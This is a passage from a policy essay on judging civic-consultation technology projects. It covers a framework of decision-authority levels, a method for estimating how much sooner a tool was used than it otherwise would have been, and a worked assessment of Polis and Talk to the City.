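| L0 | Nothing, because the authority decides alone | The council sets the timetable |
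| L1 | Informs the authority | Residents make recommendations, which the council uses as it likes |
| L2 | Specifies a decision that takes effect by default | Residents write the timetable, and the council can change or veto it only by a procedure fixed in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The council must adopt the residents' timetable if it is lawful and feasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically and binds | Any plan to cut evening buses by more than a tenth triggers a binding process |
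| L5 | Governs itself | Residents' bodies, with checks and balances, also decide when and how to hold these processes |

Ovadya and colleagues put the Anthropic project "arguably" at L1. By their definitions, the other three belong there too. None of the four authorities was obliged to adopt anything. Taiwanese officials discussed the statements people agreed on but kept the power to write the rules. Warren County promised only to look at the results, and California's recommendations are meant to guide policy.

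Reaching L2 would have taken only modest changes. Anthropic could have published its rules for merging, rewording and rejecting principles before anyone voted. Warren County could hardly have let an online vote write its whole land-use plan, but it could have chosen one small decision, such as the design of a park, and promised to follow the result unless the cost exceeded a stated limit.

An authority can bind itself to a badly made decision, so a higher level isn't always better. The framework therefore assesses the quality of a process separately. Ovadya and colleagues ask, for example, whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the process can withstand manipulation, and whether the authority can carry out the result. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which puts it at L4, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. In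 Bowling Green, nobody knows how representative the participants were, which is a good reason not to make such a vote binding.

The framework is less useful for comparing L1 projects. A report that leads to new taxi rules and one that nobody reads get the same level, because in both cases the authority was free to decide whether to act. A lab should therefore also publish how many recommendations received a reasoned reply, how many the authority adopted, and how many of those it had already planned.

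### Judging a project afterwards

Even a consultation that changes a decision may not have been worth funding as DTD. The funder also needs to know how much sooner the change happened because of the tool, and whether it reduced a risk. Time gained can be estimated as

date when users would otherwise have had a comparable tool − date of first real use

Both dates need strict definitions. First real use should mean that a public body applied the tool to a decision it was about to make, so a conference demonstration doesn't count. A comparable tool must do the same job for the same users at a price they can afford. An expensive product for multinational companies gives a funder little evidence of what a town of 9,000 people could have used.

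The date a public body would otherwise have got a similar tool is always partly a guess, so the evaluator should give a range. Suppose a town first uses a lab's tool in March. A company releases a similar one in September, and councils usually take three to nine months to approve new software. Without the lab, the town would have had the company's tool between December and the following June, so the lab gave it a tool 9 to 15 months earlier. If the company copied the lab's published code, its tool might have taken longer without it, and the true figure could be higher.

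The evaluator also has to find out what users would have done without either tool. The town might have held three poorly attended meetings, or a planner might have read all 600 comments over a fortnight and reached the same conclusion. In the second case, the lab saved two weeks of a planner's time, which is useful but has little to do with DTD. People don't reliably remember what they would have done, so the lab should ask before the consultation starts.

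One cheap method is to have each councillor privately write down how they expect to vote and give the answer to an auditor, who later compares it with the actual vote. Councillors also change their minds for other reasons, so the lab needs to compare the results with similar decisions made without the tool. Suppose the actual majority differs from the expected one in 4 of 10 decisions with the tool and 2 of 10 without it. With so few decisions, the difference could easily be chance, while 40 of 100 against 20 of 100 would be convincing. At four consultations a year, one lab would need 25 years to reach 100 decisions with the tool, so labs should agree on a common form and pool their results.

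Evaluators can judge whether a risk fell only if somebody named it beforehand. The effects of the consultation on the Los Angeles fires are easier to measure than most, because the hazard is specific and some of the proposed remedies can be counted. The state could record how many miles of power line utilities planned to bury before the consultation, how many they planned to bury afterwards, and how many they buried. It could do the same for homes that meet a stricter building standard.

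Ovadya and colleagues believe that wider use of democratic processes would help good actors more than bad ones, for instance by letting a government or company show that its intentions are benign. If so, adopting these processes would be protective in itself, even if no particular risk fell. They give reasons but no measurements, so a funder can treat this belief as grounds for trying a project and still ask for evidence at the end.

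### Applying the method to Polis and Talk to the City

Both tools have been public long enough for a first attempt.

| | Polis | Talk to the City |
|---|---|---|
| First real use | By 2015, in Taiwan's Uber dispute | Volunteers analysed real public comments in May 2024, but no public decision clearly followed |
| Comparable tools | Twitter began testing what became Community Notes in 2021, for a different purpose | Sensemaker had its first large live consultation in February and March 2025 |
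| What users would have done otherwise | Meetings, surveys and petitions | Read the comments by hand, or given them to a general-purpose LLM |
| Time gained | Possibly years | Between nothing and about nine months, if the volunteers' analysis counts as real use |
| Fall in a named risk | Not measured | Not measured |

Polis has the stronger case. In 2025, ten years after the Uber conversation, one of the world's richest technology companies helped run a consultation in Kentucky and still used Polis to collect the votes. This suggests that no company had built an obviously better replacement. But it does not prove that Polis was ten years ahead, because a good free tool gives others less reason to build their own.

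Much of the credit for the early lead also belongs to the start-up that created Polis. A funder assessing the Computational Democracy Project should therefore ask what would have happened to Polis if the non-profit had not taken it over in 2018. Volunteers might have maintained the code, or Warren County might have had to find another tool. The start-up's former staff could probably say which was more likely.

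For Talk to the City, the range of zero to nine months depends on generous assumptions. The upper figure is the time between the Japanese volunteers' analysis in May 2024 and the start of the Bowling Green consultation. This counts the volunteers as users, although the agency that collected the comments may never have seen their report. The lower figure is plausible because people were already using LLMs to summarise Polis comments in 2023, so a determined official could have managed without a special tool.

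The true gain could also be larger. If Jigsaw's engineers learned from Talk to the City, Sensemaker might have arrived later without it, and the AI Objectives Institute would deserve credit for some of the 28 days Bowling Green saved. The public record of both projects doesn't establish whether they did. A funder could narrow the range by interviewing a handful of people at Jigsaw, the institute and the Japanese agency, preferably while they still remember the dates.

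Interviews can't show whether either tool reduced a risk to humanity, because nobody chose a measure when the work began. The closest evidence from the four deployments is one principle in the training of Claude 3 and some building rules in Los Angeles. An evaluator could do better with California's AI consultation. Its participants want companies to be accountable for harm, so the evaluator could record now which bills the legislature was already considering and check in a year which of them had changed.
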